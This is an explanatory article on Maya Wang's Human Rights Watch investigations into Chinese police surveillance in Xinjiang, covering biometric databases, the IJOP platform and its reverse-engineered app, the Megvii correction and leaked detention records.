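# Maya Wang's Human Rights Watch reporting on AI-enabled surveillance in China

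## Maya Wang's role and the first reports on police databases, 2017 to 2018

Maya Wang is a researcher at Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses by governments. Much of her work concerns how Chinese police collect personal data and use it to decide whom to question, restrict or detain. Its main subject is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs. The IJOP gathers data on residents and alerts officials to people it flags. Police in several countries have tried predictive policing, which uses data to pick out people or places for attention before any crime is established. Wang's reports matter because they showed that some of the people flagged by one such system were detained indefinitely without charge or trial.

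Wang was a senior China researcher at Human Rights Watch during the investigations described below, and ChinaFile's contributor page *Maya Wang* listed her in that post in October 2017. She later became associate director in the organisation's Asia division, and was acting China director by November 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). An undated staff biography lists her as associate China director. By February 2026 she was deputy Asia director, according to The Tribune's *China deepened nationwide repression in 2025, says Human Rights Watch report* and her current Human Rights Watch biography. Women in AI Ethics included her in its annual list, 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, in 2021.

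Sophie Richardson was Human Rights Watch's China director in 2017 and 2018. The organisation leaves many of its news releases unsigned, and its 2017 releases on DNA, voice samples and police databases quote Richardson but name no author. Wang's biography credits her with original research on biometrics and big data in China, so she probably contributed to these releases, but they should be credited to the organisation. She is on record as the author of the first IJOP report, the book-length report of September 2018 and a newspaper article on court blacklists.

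### Chinese policing and the campaign in Xinjiang

Each Chinese citizen has a national identity number and needs the card that carries it for many public and private services. Hotels, airlines, railways and internet cafés register customers by this number. An officer who has it can therefore link records that separate agencies and companies keep. Another long-standing system, the hukou, or household registration, ties each person to a registered place of residence. Anyone living elsewhere counts as a migrant, and police repeatedly single out migrants for data collection.

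The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, had almost no outside oversight. Police needed no court order to conduct surveillance and did not have to report it to any other agency. A superior in the investigating unit could approve even wiretaps in serious criminal cases. China had no general law protecting personal data at the time, and people who looked into state surveillance risked a charge of stealing state secrets.

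In Xinjiang, police used these powers on a population that the government distrusted as a whole. The region has about 13 million Turkic Muslims, including Uyghurs and Kazakhs. In May 2014, during a run of deadly attacks that the authorities attributed to Uyghurs, the government began its Strike Hard Campaign against what it calls violent terrorism. The campaign grew much harsher after Chen Quanguo, who had come from Tibet, became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Officials sorted families into "trustworthy", "average" and "untrustworthy", partly based on their relatives and any contacts abroad.

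The authorities also sent people to political education camps, where detainees had to study Mandarin, sing Party songs and memorise rules. The camps had no basis in Chinese law; the government called them vocational training centres. The usual estimate of about one million detainees in 2018 is best read as an order of magnitude, because it rests on two extrapolations, one by the researcher Adrian Zenz from a leaked police report and one by the group Chinese Human Rights Defenders from what villagers in Kashgar prefecture said about their own villages.

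### DNA and voice samples, 2017

In May 2017 Human Rights Watch described a national police DNA database that held profiles of more than 40 million people by late 2015. Only 1.5 million of its 44 million entries were physical evidence from crime scenes. Police had taken many of the samples from people they did not suspect of any crime, such as migrant workers, applicants for identity cards, dissidents and Uyghurs. In notices, local police stations gave vague reasons, such as gathering "basic information" or ensuring stability. In 2013 police took DNA from more than 5,000 male students at a college in Shandong province. The college told journalists that the police wanted a database of migrants, while the police said they were investigating thefts on campus.

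Refusing to give a sample was risky. When police took a human rights lawyer into custody in 2014, he objected that he was not a criminal suspect. The officers did not take his sample, but they turned his administrative case into a criminal one and detained him for eight days.

A DNA profile from a cousin or an aunt can also lead police to someone who never gave a sample. Police in Henan province were collecting data on the male line to map family trees. In 2020, when the national collection was again in the news, Wang said in ABS-CBN's *China collects DNA from tens of millions, using US gear* that Chinese authorities punish whole families for one member's activism, so knowing who is related to whom would have "a chilling effect on society as a whole".

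The voice database was smaller and newer. According to Human Rights Watch (2017), the ministry began building it in 2012, and police in Anhui, a pilot province, had collected 70,000 voice patterns by 2015. Officers collected them along with fingerprints, palm prints, urine and DNA. The people they sampled included migrant workers in Anhui, Uyghur migrants in the city of Zhengzhou, passport applicants in Xinjiang and three women suspected of sex work. Scientists on the project said the database was meant to identify speakers in recordings from crimes, and state media reported that police had used it to solve fraud and kidnapping cases.

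The Anhui company iFlytek had also helped set up a pilot system that monitored live telephone calls for known voices and alerted the police. A speech recognition expert told Human Rights Watch that such a system could search at most 50 lines at once for a single voice. That limit reflected the technology of 2017, and the stored voice samples remain usable as the technology improves.

*China: Minority Region Collects DNA from Millions*, the last of Human Rights Watch's 2017 biometrics reports, covered only Xinjiang. Authorities there were collecting DNA, blood types, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from all residents aged 12 to 65. They also collected them from people of any age who were "focus personnel", the categories of people Chinese police single out for monitoring, or members of their families. Party officials and police took the fingerprints, photographs and iris scans, often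 on home visits. Health workers took blood during a free annual check-up scheme called Physicals for All, then gave the county police the blood types and the blood cards for DNA profiling. Officials stored all the data under each person's identity number.

The evidence for this is unusually good, because the Aksu city government posted the official guidelines on its website and Human Rights Watch translated them in full. The guidelines required police to check that a person's biometrics were on file before handling any hukou business, including school enrolment and passports. Public descriptions of the check-ups mentioned ultrasounds and routine blood work but not DNA. It is unclear whether participants were told about the DNA collection on the day. A Uyghur from Kashgar who attended in 2016 said that staying away would have looked like a "thought problem", meaning disloyalty. The state news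 agency Xinhua counted 18.8 million participants in the check-ups in 2017, but nobody has published the number of DNA profiles that resulted. Human Rights Watch (2022) later reported mass DNA collection in Tibet too, but did not find that police there had used health checks for it.

### The Police Cloud

In November 2017, Human Rights Watch's *China: Police 'Big Data' Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* described the Police Cloud, a set of provincial police data systems that the ministry had ordered in 2015. These systems combine the samples with other data. Researchers worked from tender documents from Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin, in which police bureaus invite companies to bid for a contract.

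Weihai, a city in Shandong, planned to combine 63 types of police data with 115 types from 43 other departments and industries. The police files already covered addresses, family relations, religious affiliation and birth control methods. The city would add patients' names and illnesses, the names and grievances of petitioners (people who complain to higher authorities, usually about official abuse), social media account names, and the senders, recipients and declared contents of parcels. Police in Xuzhou, a city in Jiangsu, bought shopping and browsing records from outside companies.

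The ministry divided focus personnel into seven categories: petitioners, people who "undermine stability", people involved in terrorism, major criminals, people involved with drugs, wanted persons, and people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances". Undermining stability can cover almost anything, and people have no right to know that they are on the list. Police in Tianjin wanted a system that could also monitor "people who have extreme thoughts" and "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang".

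Police hoped to anticipate what these people would do. The system in Jinan, Shandong's capital, would raise an alert on unusual patterns, such as someone with a home in the city repeatedly staying in its hotels. It would treat two people as associates if they had travelled together twice or gone to internet cafés together more than twice. It would also monitor focus personnel arriving in the city and send officers warnings based on combinations of traits that included ethnicity and criminal record.

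A case reported in the Shandong press illustrates how this worked in practice. On 17 September 2015 a man named Mai, whom police had on file as a drug user, checked into a hotel at 12:54. Officers received a text message and went to see him. They put him under closer monitoring because they found that his sister had been punished for "endangering state security". This kind of system is crude, though it can still affect a great many people. It involved little prediction, since the computer matched a hotel registration against a list and the officers then extended suspicion from one relative to another.

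Human Rights Watch said it doubted that the Police Cloud did everything police had ordered. Chinese academics had written that other agencies resisted handing over data, that front-line officers collected it carelessly, and that few police could analyse it. Two outside experts doubted that police had enough data to track large numbers of people in real time. The following February, Wang told the Associated Press that police elsewhere in China were building similar tools but did not deploy them as extensively as police in Xinjiang did. When someone posted the Police Cloud report on a popular forum, censors removed the whole discussion within hours, according to a Human Rights Watch essay by one of its surveillance researchers.

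In December 2017, Wang wrote *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* for The Wall Street Journal. The article described a list that courts keep of people who have failed to carry out court orders. One of them, the lawyer Li Xiaolin, could not buy a plane ticket because a court had judged his written apology "insincere". The specific cases in the article have held up better than its broader claim that the government would rate citizens on everything from shopping habits to online speech. In 2021, Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German institute for research on China, found a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes aimed mostly at companies, with no single national score for individuals.

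### The first IJOP report

Human Rights Watch published *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* in February 2018. The Associated Press named Wang as its author in a story that Dawn ran as *China using personal data as repression tool in Xinjiang* (2018). She drew on procurement documents (government tender notices and contracts), officials' published accounts of their work, and interviews.

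Xinjiang police had been posting notices about the IJOP since August 2016. The supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. The system took in data from:

- cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, placed at schools, supermarkets, entertainment venues and the homes of religious figures;
- "wifi sniffers", devices that record the unique addresses of phones and computers nearby;
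- security checkpoints, which sent in number plates and identity card numbers and received warnings back in real time;
- visitor systems at the gates of residential compounds.

The IJOP also drew on existing files on vehicles, health, family planning, banking and legal matters. Teams of officials gathered more information by visiting homes, in some cases daily, and reporting on each family. A businessman from Urumqi, the regional capital, gave Wang a form he had been required to fill in for the IJOP in 2017. It asked how often he prayed, which mosque he attended, where he had travelled, and whether the IJOP had already flagged him.

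The IJOP sent lists of flagged people to police and local officials, who were supposed to act the same day, usually with a visit. They weighed each flag against other information, such as how the person behaved at political study meetings. Two teams of visiting officials wrote in their work reports that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken" into custody. Police then questioned detainees in a detention centre or political education camp for an unpredictable length of time, after which detainees faced prison or more indoctrination. Two interviewees had watched the computer produce lists of people for police to round up. One official post described police using the IJOP to analyse local cadres before sending them to what it called a training centre. The two crime-fighting successes that police had publicised involved a petty thief and an unlawful financial transaction.

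Wang said that her organisation could now show for the first time that big data and predictive policing in China enabled officials "to arbitrarily detain people". The evidence supports that, but it does not show how many people the IJOP flagged or what share of them were detained. Radio Free Asia's *China Sets Up 'Big Data' System For Preventive Policing in Xinjiang* cited a security official's figure of 120,000 Uyghurs in camps in Kashgar prefecture alone, but police had other grounds for detention, so the figure cannot be attributed to the IJOP.

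Wang also did not know how the system chose its names. One team of officials mentioned villagers who had let their phone bills lapse without a reason. The best-known example, a farmer who buys 15 kilos of fertiliser instead of his usual five, comes from a 2016 article about an unnamed data platform in one Kashgar county. That platform may or may not have been the IJOP. The Associated Press went further than the report by describing one central database that calculated citizens' political risk. Wang left open whether the IJOP was connected to the police's biometric databases.

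### Daily life under surveillance

Seven months later, Human Rights Watch published *Eradicating Ideological Viruses*, which Wang researched and wrote. Between March and August 2018, the organisation interviewed 58 people outside China, including five former detainees and 38 relatives of detainees. Only 19 of the interviewees had left Xinjiang since January 2017. More were Kazakh (32) than Uyghur (23), because most of the people who had recently left could be found in Kazakhstan. Wang thought this might understate what Uyghurs faced.

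Interviewees described how the data was collected and what it was like to be its subject, details missing from tender notices. In some places officials had fixed a QR code to every home and scanned it every day or two, checking who was inside and asking visitors why they had come. Police stopped a driver, plugged his iPhone into a device for five minutes and handed it back without saying what they were looking for. People did not know which apps or files were forbidden, and one man said police would check a phone and delete the unlawful content for 500 yuan. Another interviewee had seen police record people's gait by making them walk back and forth.

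Much of the surveillance did not require computers. Authorities encouraged neighbours to inform on anyone who had relatives abroad, owned a welding machine, skipped the flag-raising ceremony or had been "recommended by the IJOP", so people flagged by the system also came under suspicion from those around them. More than a million officials made compulsory stays in people's homes, for at least five days every two months. One woman told Wang's team that she would run away if someone crossed the street to talk to her, because she was afraid of accidentally saying the wrong thing.

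The same testimony describes how officials falsified records. Five officials were assigned to take turns watching a woman under house arrest and document each check. In one session, they photographed her in several settings, pretending to read propaganda with her or prepare a bed for the night, and for the next few days they only telephoned. The photographs went into the record as proof of visits that never took place. Chinese academics had made a similar complaint about the Police Cloud. A system that flags people based on such records will make mistakes, and nobody in Xinjiang could contest them.

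### What procurement documents can prove

Police in China rarely discuss their systems with outsiders, but their procurement notices are often public, so the early reports rely mainly on procurement documents. These are good evidence of what police intend to do, as when a bureau asks bidders for software that can track "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang". They are weak evidence of how well the systems work, because a company may fail to deliver, the promised data may never arrive, or officers may ignore the result.

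In September 2016 Xinjiang police invited bids for 12 DNA sequencers and related supplies. The full tender was not public, but four experts told Human Rights Watch that the order suggested large-scale profiling. Police rarely confirm such purchases, but in May 2017 the South China Morning Post reported that they had confirmed they were buying at least US$8.7 million of equipment, according to *CHINA-INTERNAL: DNA Testing in Xinjiang*, a digest by the Indian research centre CCAS. Yves Moreau, a computational biologist, estimated that the machines could process up to 10,000 samples a day at full capacity. His estimate did not show how many samples police actually processed, and only the Aksu guidelines established that mass collection was under way.

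This kind of research also depends on which documents researchers can find. Human Rights Watch studied the Police Cloud in Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin because documents from those places were available, and Shandong and Jiangsu claimed to have some of the most advanced systems in the country. Larger collections have since reduced that problem. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and found an enormous build-up of equipment, with coordination that was "partial at best" and uncertain effectiveness. Researchers still use this method. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the research group Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) that draws on more than 300,000 government and company records.

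The IJOP report had stronger evidence than the Police Cloud report because Wang could compare the notices with officials' accounts of using the system and the testimony of people who had seen it running. She still did not have the software. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the IJOP phone app, which officials use to send data to the platform and receive orders from it.

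## The Xinjiang police app taken apart in 2019

Wang came across the IJOP app, which anyone could download at the time, while searching for information about the platform. By the end of 2018 it had vanished from app stores, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*, but she already had a copy. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019), which Wang researched and wrote, describes the app's screens and code. They showed what kinds of people and behaviour the system flagged, adding detail to her first IJOP report, which had shown that it flagged people.

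### How the team opened the app

Every app carries a digital certificate that works as its developer's signature. In the Human Rights Watch interview *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), Wang explained that the IJOP app's certificate matched that of another app, which Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC) had released on a Chinese government website. A person who knew the IJOP app also recognised the screenshots.

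HBFEC belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), whose subsidiary Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi supplied the IJOP itself. CETC sold HBFEC in 2017 but kept a stake of nearly 40 per cent. Another CETC subsidiary, the camera maker Hikvision, won a contract that year to supply equipment for the platform. In February 2019 Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of CETC and HBFEC to ask, among other things, how the system identified "problematic" people. Neither had replied when the report went to press.

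Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the app, examining its code and screens to learn what it does. The organisation's information security director first extracted the app's Chinese phrases. Wang could make out "religious atmosphere", "package delivery" and "arrest", but not how they fitted together. In November 2018 the Berlin security company Cure53 spent ten days examining the code of version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017. The Open Technology Fund, a US government-funded internet freedom programme, paid for the work.

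The team had no username or password and chose not to connect to the servers, partly to avoid alerting the operators. Cure53 altered the app so that each screen would open on command without a log-in, and gave Wang copies in Chinese and English to explore. Many data-entry forms appeared intact. Other screens came up blank or crashed because they needed data from the server, so the team worked from the code for those. The findings therefore come partly from screens the team could view and partly from lists of field names, and they include no real person's file.

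Wang could not read code, and none of the engineers read Chinese. Some terms puzzled even Wang. She had to ask a key informant in Xinjiang about one category, followers of the "Six Lines", and the informant said that these were religious scholars whom the authorities considered threatening.

Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) grades 24 findings by how certain the engineers were of a human rights violation. Three have the top grade, "proven": a form that records blood type and political views, the checks on electricity use, and a form for reporting tools that could make explosives. The grade for the last is odd, since police anywhere would want to report explosives. Fifteen findings are only "assumed", meaning that the wider context was unknown. Engineers can prove that a form has a box for blood type, but Cure53 said it was not the one to settle the legal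 question of whether the box violates anyone's rights.

Human Rights Watch sometimes stated findings with more certainty than the engineers did. In its press release, it said the authorities were collecting data on people's "religious atmosphere". Cure53 had found that label in the app's database but not on any of the screens, and rated the item "assumed". Human Rights Watch kept working on the app until February 2019 and concluded from the code that a second data-entry page, which it could not rebuild, covered religious status. The claim in the press release is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for blood type.

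### Forms, reports and missions

The app had three main functions, and the first was collecting personal data. An official opened a form and picked the circumstances from a menu: a home visit, a street encounter, a political education camp, registration for foreign travel, or a Xinjiang hukou holder living elsewhere in China. Officials with higher privileges had a sixth option, for foreigners entering the region. The official then entered details such as height, blood type and political affiliation, and the app sent them to the central system along with the official's own location. The app also appeared to log the names, encryption and positions of nearby wifi networks, but neither Cure53 nor Wang could establish why.

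On some of these occasions the official also had to say whether the person belonged to one of 36 "person types". Several types related to security, such as people released after sentences for the 2009 Urumqi riots, relatives of people who had blown themselves up, and people who knew welding and how to make explosives. Others covered people who had gone on the Hajj without state permission, collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", had more children than the rules allowed, stopped using a smartphone, or seldom used their front door. People who had been in political education were also a type, so having been detained was a reason for further attention. Another type was a household whose electricity meter number was missing from the home-visit data, which might mean only that an official had forgotten to write it down.

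The second function was filing reports. Officials could describe a person, vehicle, object or event they found suspicious, give its location and attach photographs or recordings.

The third function, "investigative missions", ran the other way. The central system sent an official an alert about a person, vehicle or event, and the official had to investigate and send back a form. The programmers had left a mock alert in the code about one Zhang San, a stock name like John Smith, who had "repeatedly appeared in inappropriate locations" and displayed "strong religiousness". Real alerts came with menus of possible explanations:

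| What set off the alert | Explanations the official could choose |
| --- | --- |
| A household used an "unusual" amount of electricity | New appliances; renovation; farmer; cutting or welding tools with no reasonable domestic use; no explanation; other |
| An identity card went "off-grid" | Work elsewhere; school; a tour; hospital; moved hukou; left the country; left Xinjiang; criminal detention; political education; whereabouts unclear; other |
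| A vehicle went "off-grid" | Outside Xinjiang; unused; under repair; unusable; lent; sold; other |
| Someone stayed abroad "too long" | Studying; doing business; tourism; other |
| Someone used a phone registered to another person | Lent; account opened without the person's permission; other |

The menu for identity cards includes criminal detention and political education, so the IJOP could apparently send an official to look for someone the state had already locked up. From another option, "left Xinjiang", Human Rights Watch inferred that the IJOP was probably not connected to police systems elsewhere in China, since it would presumably have had that information already. A phone that went off-grid also set off an alert. Wang told Bloomberg that some residents had buried their phones in the desert because they suspected the phones were being used to monitor them, a step that could later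 have brought them under suspicion.

Cure53 noted that police might use the alert about unusual electricity use to look for indoor cannabis or cryptocurrency mining. The same system also received records of parcel deliveries, including X-ray photographs of the parcels, and sent officials to search people's phones. For some missions, officials had to log whether a person used any of 51 "suspicious" network tools. The list included WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype, iMessage and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise internet traffic and get around blocking. Using these tools was not a criminal offence under Chinese law, according to Human Rights Watch. One woman living abroad said officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone when he was in Xinjiang. He told them that it had come with the phone, and she sent him the receipt they asked for. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him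 to a political education camp.

Police could also investigate people because of what a relative did. Twelve categories of "problematic" people consisted entirely of relatives, including those of someone who had left the country three days earlier, could not be contacted or had opened a new phone account. A separate set of alerts, the "four associations", covered people linked to a case, a fugitive, someone abroad or someone under special watch. The code had fields for the number and length of contacts and, apparently, for journeys taken together.

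A student abroad, whom the report calls Aylin, said an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, and the official said she was lying and that it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally hung up, then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin. The case fits the app's rule about phones registered to someone else, but Aylin's account does not show that an IJOP alert led to the detentions.

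The app also monitored the officials who used it. One screen, "my score", rated their progress on IJOP tasks, and another let supervisors follow the work of those below them. Officials from ethnic minorities had particular reason to complete their tasks, because under the Strike Hard Campaign the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. The screens do not show whether marking someone as suspicious raised an official's score. Even without such a reward, an official who wrongly cleared someone had more to fear than one who passed the case to the police.

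### One alert from start to finish

In July 2016 Xinjiang began introducing "real name" registration at petrol stations. Equipment at the entrance reads a car's number plate, and the driver has to swipe an identity card before filling the tank. If a woman borrows her brother's car and stops for petrol, the station's records link her to a car registered to him.

Those records go to the IJOP, which compares the buyer with the registered owner and detects that they differ. It sends a nearby official an alert about a "mismatch between the person and the vehicle", with the time and frequency of visits to the station. The official looks into it, chooses a reason from a menu (borrowed, bought or sold, rental, hired, or other), and decides whether the incident is suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

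Human Rights Watch rebuilt the alert screen but knew the reply form only from the code. It could not tell how officials normally checked a driver's story or how often they passed a case on. If the official picks "borrowed" and sees nothing suspicious, the matter may end there. But one of the 36 person types is also based on a mismatch between person and car, so the errand could come up again the next time someone fills in a form about her.

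At checkpoints, the system could "match" a passer-by through an identity card, a face, or the serial numbers of a phone and its network hardware. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that collected these numbers without people's knowledge. After a match, the officer received an alert with one of three instructions: collect information from the person, hold the person for interrogation, or make an immediate arrest.

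Cure53 found signs that headquarters set these instructions, though officers might have been able to edit them. In the code the firm printed, the app checks the form before the officer submits it. If the arrest section is showing and the box is unticked, the app prompts the officer to confirm that he has made the arrest. It is unknown whether a person at headquarters or a program chose the instruction.

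Alim, a former detainee, set off an orange alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall a week after his release. Police took him to the station and advised him to avoid public places. When he pointed out that he had moved around freely all week, they replied that they updated the list every day. Wang compared the checkpoints to "virtual fences" and described the camps as one enclosure inside a series of larger ones.

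### How much of this was artificial intelligence

Wang found that much of the IJOP appeared to work through simple conditional statements, "if a, then b". Hardly anything in the petrol example requires artificial intelligence. The rule is to investigate drivers who are not the registered owner, and a spreadsheet could check that. Identifying an "overdue" traveller or a phone that has gone silent requires only a date and a cut-off.

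More advanced technology had a peripheral role in the system. The app could check a face against the photograph on an identity card, and some checkpoints and street cameras used facial recognition. Officials entered a car's colour, type and number plate, which presumably helped cameras recognise it later. These tools mainly established who someone was or where a car had gone. In the missions Wang could reconstruct, a rule then triggered the alert and an official judged the explanation.

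The finding applies only to the app, and the central system remained "largely a black box". The definition of an "unusual" amount of electricity was in that system and could have been a fixed number or the output of a statistical model. CETC had announced in 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism from data on everyday behaviour. Researchers linked to CETC and the Xinjiang police had also published an article on using electricity consumption to predict how much of a political threat someone posed. The builders clearly wanted something more sophisticated than if-then rules, but nobody outside knows how far they had got by 2019.

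Bloomberg reported that the system was "more sophisticated than previously known", which is fair if it refers to the range of data. Wang called the system "crude and labor-intensive" in the Human Rights Watch interview.

The harm therefore did not depend on advanced AI, and a law that regulated only advanced AI would not have covered most of this system. A crude rule was dangerous because the police could link almost any record to an identity number, had officials in every village to follow up the alerts, and faced no court or newspaper that could stop them. The petrol rule would be a nuisance in a place where a driver can refuse to answer and complain to a judge, but in Xinjiang a wrong answer could contribute to indefinite detention.

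Better AI could still make such a system worse. Its main constraint was labour. One official wrote that colleagues' eyes were "so tired and reddened" from working hard to meet the IJOP's requirements, and Wang questioned how long the authorities could keep up the pace. Software that could gather the information and judge the explanations would ease that constraint and could apply the same bad rules to many more people.

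### The Megvii correction

The report's most serious known error concerned facial recognition. The version published on 2 May 2019 said the app used a function by Face++, a brand of the Beijing start-up Megvii, to match faces with identity photographs and to compare pictures on different documents. The report also named Face++, CETC, HBFEC, Baidu and Hikvision among the companies that should make sure their business did not support the Strike Hard Campaign.

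Megvii had told Human Rights Watch on 1 May that it had no relationship with the IJOP. It also complained to Bloomberg that it had not received the full report before publication. In an early version of Bloomberg's story, which the Press Herald carried, Megvii said it had a contract with CETC, licensing Face++ for e-government services such as paying bills. That contract might explain how the code got into an app by a CETC subsidiary, but nobody has shown that it does. FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question* called the matter "a mystery".

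Human Rights Watch backed down in stages. It first added a note that the original text "did not precisely convey our analysis at that time". In the note, the organisation also said that the code might have been left in the app without being deployed and that it had reached no conclusion about Megvii's role. The wording is preserved in the South China Morning Post article *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. The newspaper's owner, Alibaba, was an investor in Megvii. On 27 May Megvii contacted the organisation again and said its access logs showed that the Face++ account in the code had never been active.

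Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the code, which was in the log-in function, was inoperable. The final text in its *Corrections* says that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app that Human Rights Watch had examined. The organisation removed Face++'s name from its recommendations but kept the recommendations, which it considered relevant to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang.

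By then, the first claim had made Megvii's investors nervous, and its executives had held a conference call to reassure them. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* noted that the US government was reportedly considering whether to cut the company off from American technology. Ordonez and Jung (2019) of ABC News added an update about the correction to *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* on 6 June. The corrected report still describes a face-matching function in the app but no longer attributes it to Megvii.

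The error shows that reverse engineering can mislead, because developers leave unused code behind. Cure53 had already found one example. Wang's team suspected that police used the app to scan books for banned titles, but Cure53 found that no other part of the app used that code. None of the firm's 24 findings dealt with Face++. The evidence for the missions is stronger, because most of them appear as detailed forms with several connected screens and labels specific to Xinjiang. One list of reasons for a missing identity card includes "political education", which is unlikely to be there by accident.

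### The claim of precision

The Chinese government has justified surveillance in Xinjiang as a way to prevent terrorism, and the authorities have claimed that their systems target terrorists "with precision". Attacks in the region included the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014, and in March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Parts of the app fit this purpose. Officials had to look out for explosives, violent videos and "adherents of Wahhabism", a term that suggests an ultra-conservative form of Islam.

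Most of the triggers have no clear connection to terrorism. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on only one page, the reply form about phone searches, although related pages mentioned violent media. Many of the rules could apply to residents of any ethnicity or religion, which supports the finding that the system collected data on everyone. Even the security categories are hard to trust, because Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that authorities can punish people for an "abnormal" beard.

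Even if all 13,000 people in the government's figure were terrorists, and all came from the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims, they would be only one in a thousand of that population over about five years. Rules that flag people for using borrowed cars, getting new phone numbers or taking long trips must catch far more people than that, so nearly everyone they flag will have nothing to do with terrorism. Sorting them out would take very good follow-up, but in the app the follow-up consisted largely of a menu and an official's opinion.

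The app contains the rules and forms but not the completed cases, so it does not show how checks ended. A defender of the system could therefore argue that an alert was only a reason to check, and that most checks may have ended harmlessly. Evidence about what happened to particular people came later, from leaked police records such as the Aksu List.

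## Leaked police records and surveillance beyond Xinjiang

### The Aksu List

In August 2020, Radio Free Asia's Uyghur Service gave Human Rights Watch an Excel spreadsheet called "List of IJOP Trainees". It names more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom officials sent to political education camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. Entries give the date of detention, the batch in which the IJOP flagged the person, and the reason in a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch published its analysis of this Aksu List that December in an unsigned release, with Wang as spokesperson.

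The file came from an anonymous source in Xinjiang, so researchers looked for ways to test it. Uyghurs abroad who came from the area recognised 18 names as immediate relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers appeared on the national court blacklist. Researchers found 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging app WeChat, mostly with names, photographs and locations that suggested the users were Uyghurs from Aksu. They found no published court verdicts for 20 people whose past crimes the list mentions, but the verdict database is far from complete. Coordinates embedded in recordings from the same source pointed to a building complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had already identified as a camp.

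Most of these checks show only that the people on the list exist. A list forged from stolen contact details could also have passed the WeChat and blacklist tests, and 18 names are less than 1 per cent of the list. A telephone call provided the best evidence that the entries describe real events.

One of the two foreign phone numbers on the list still worked. It was in the entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. According to the entry, the IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from that number in March 2017, and the length of each was recorded to the second. When researchers rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said Xinjiang police had interrogated Ms. T around the time of the detention recorded on the list, and had asked about the sister because she lived abroad. The two had not been in direct contact since, but the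 sister had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. The sister believed the work was forced because Ms. T had been training for a different career.

Many other entries match the app's rules on "off-grid" people and borrowed phone numbers, and officials also detained people for having the file-sharing app Zapya. Most of the flags concerned a person's relationships or communications. Some of the behaviour was decades old. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and "let his wife wear a veil" in the early 2000s. A woman was listed because in 2013 she had once gone to Kashgar and once stayed overnight in Hotan, another city in Xinjiang. One man was listed for not paying the rent on his land, and some people were listed only for being "untrustworthy" and born after 1980.

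Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for detaining about 10 per cent of the people on the list, just over 200. Four in five of these were detained because they were related to someone who had downloaded or shared forbidden material, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The remaining 40 or so, out of more than 2,000 people on the list, had supposedly downloaded or shared such material themselves. The authorities did not accuse any of the 200 of committing, supporting or planning violence. The list covers only camp detainees, and police may have sent people they suspected of violence to prison instead, so it does not show whether the IJOP ever helped to catch a terrorist. But it contradicts the claim that the system picked out criminals "with precision".

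### Quotas and unchecked forms

In mid-2019 Human Rights Watch also spoke to an official in the region who worked on IJOP cases. The official said that officers at first arrested people for spreading terrorist videos, funding a banned group or taking part in riots. Later each locality had a quota, "and so we began to arrest people randomly". They arrested drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism.

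By 2019 the officials were tired, and many of their checks had become a formality. If the IJOP had lost track of a villager, they would visit and ask whether he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. If he said yes, they entered that in the app and reported that everything was fine. "Nobody is doing this work properly," the official said. This is one anonymous account, but it agrees with earlier testimony that officials staged photographs of home visits. Human Rights Watch also published an official's screenshots of the app, showing data and alerts that its own team had been unable to see without a log-in.

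Quotas make the Aksu List harder to interpret. If officers had a number to reach, they may sometimes have recorded whatever reason they could find in the IJOP. Wang said that technology had "turbocharged" the repression, but also called predictive policing "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for it. Each description fits part of the evidence. Without call records, police might never have known that Ms. T's sister had phoned, but a quota sets the number of people to detain before anyone has looked at the data.

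### How many flagged people lost their freedom

The Aksu List leaves out people whom the IJOP flagged and officials then let go. The China Cables, secret government documents from 2017, help fill this gap. Exiled Uyghurs leaked them to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published them in November 2019. One bulletin covers a week in June 2017, when the IJOP identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention.

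About two-thirds of the people flagged that week therefore lost their freedom. This is the best available evidence against the suggestion that most alerts ended in a harmless check. But the figure covers only one week at the height of the campaign, and the total may leave out minor alerts that officials had already dismissed.

The Xinjiang Police Files, which media organisations in several countries published in May 2022, came from a hack of police computers. According to the files, the IJOP recommended more than 10,000 people in Konasheher county, Kashgar prefecture, for detention or closer examination. The files also contain photographs of about 2,900 detainees, the youngest of them 15.

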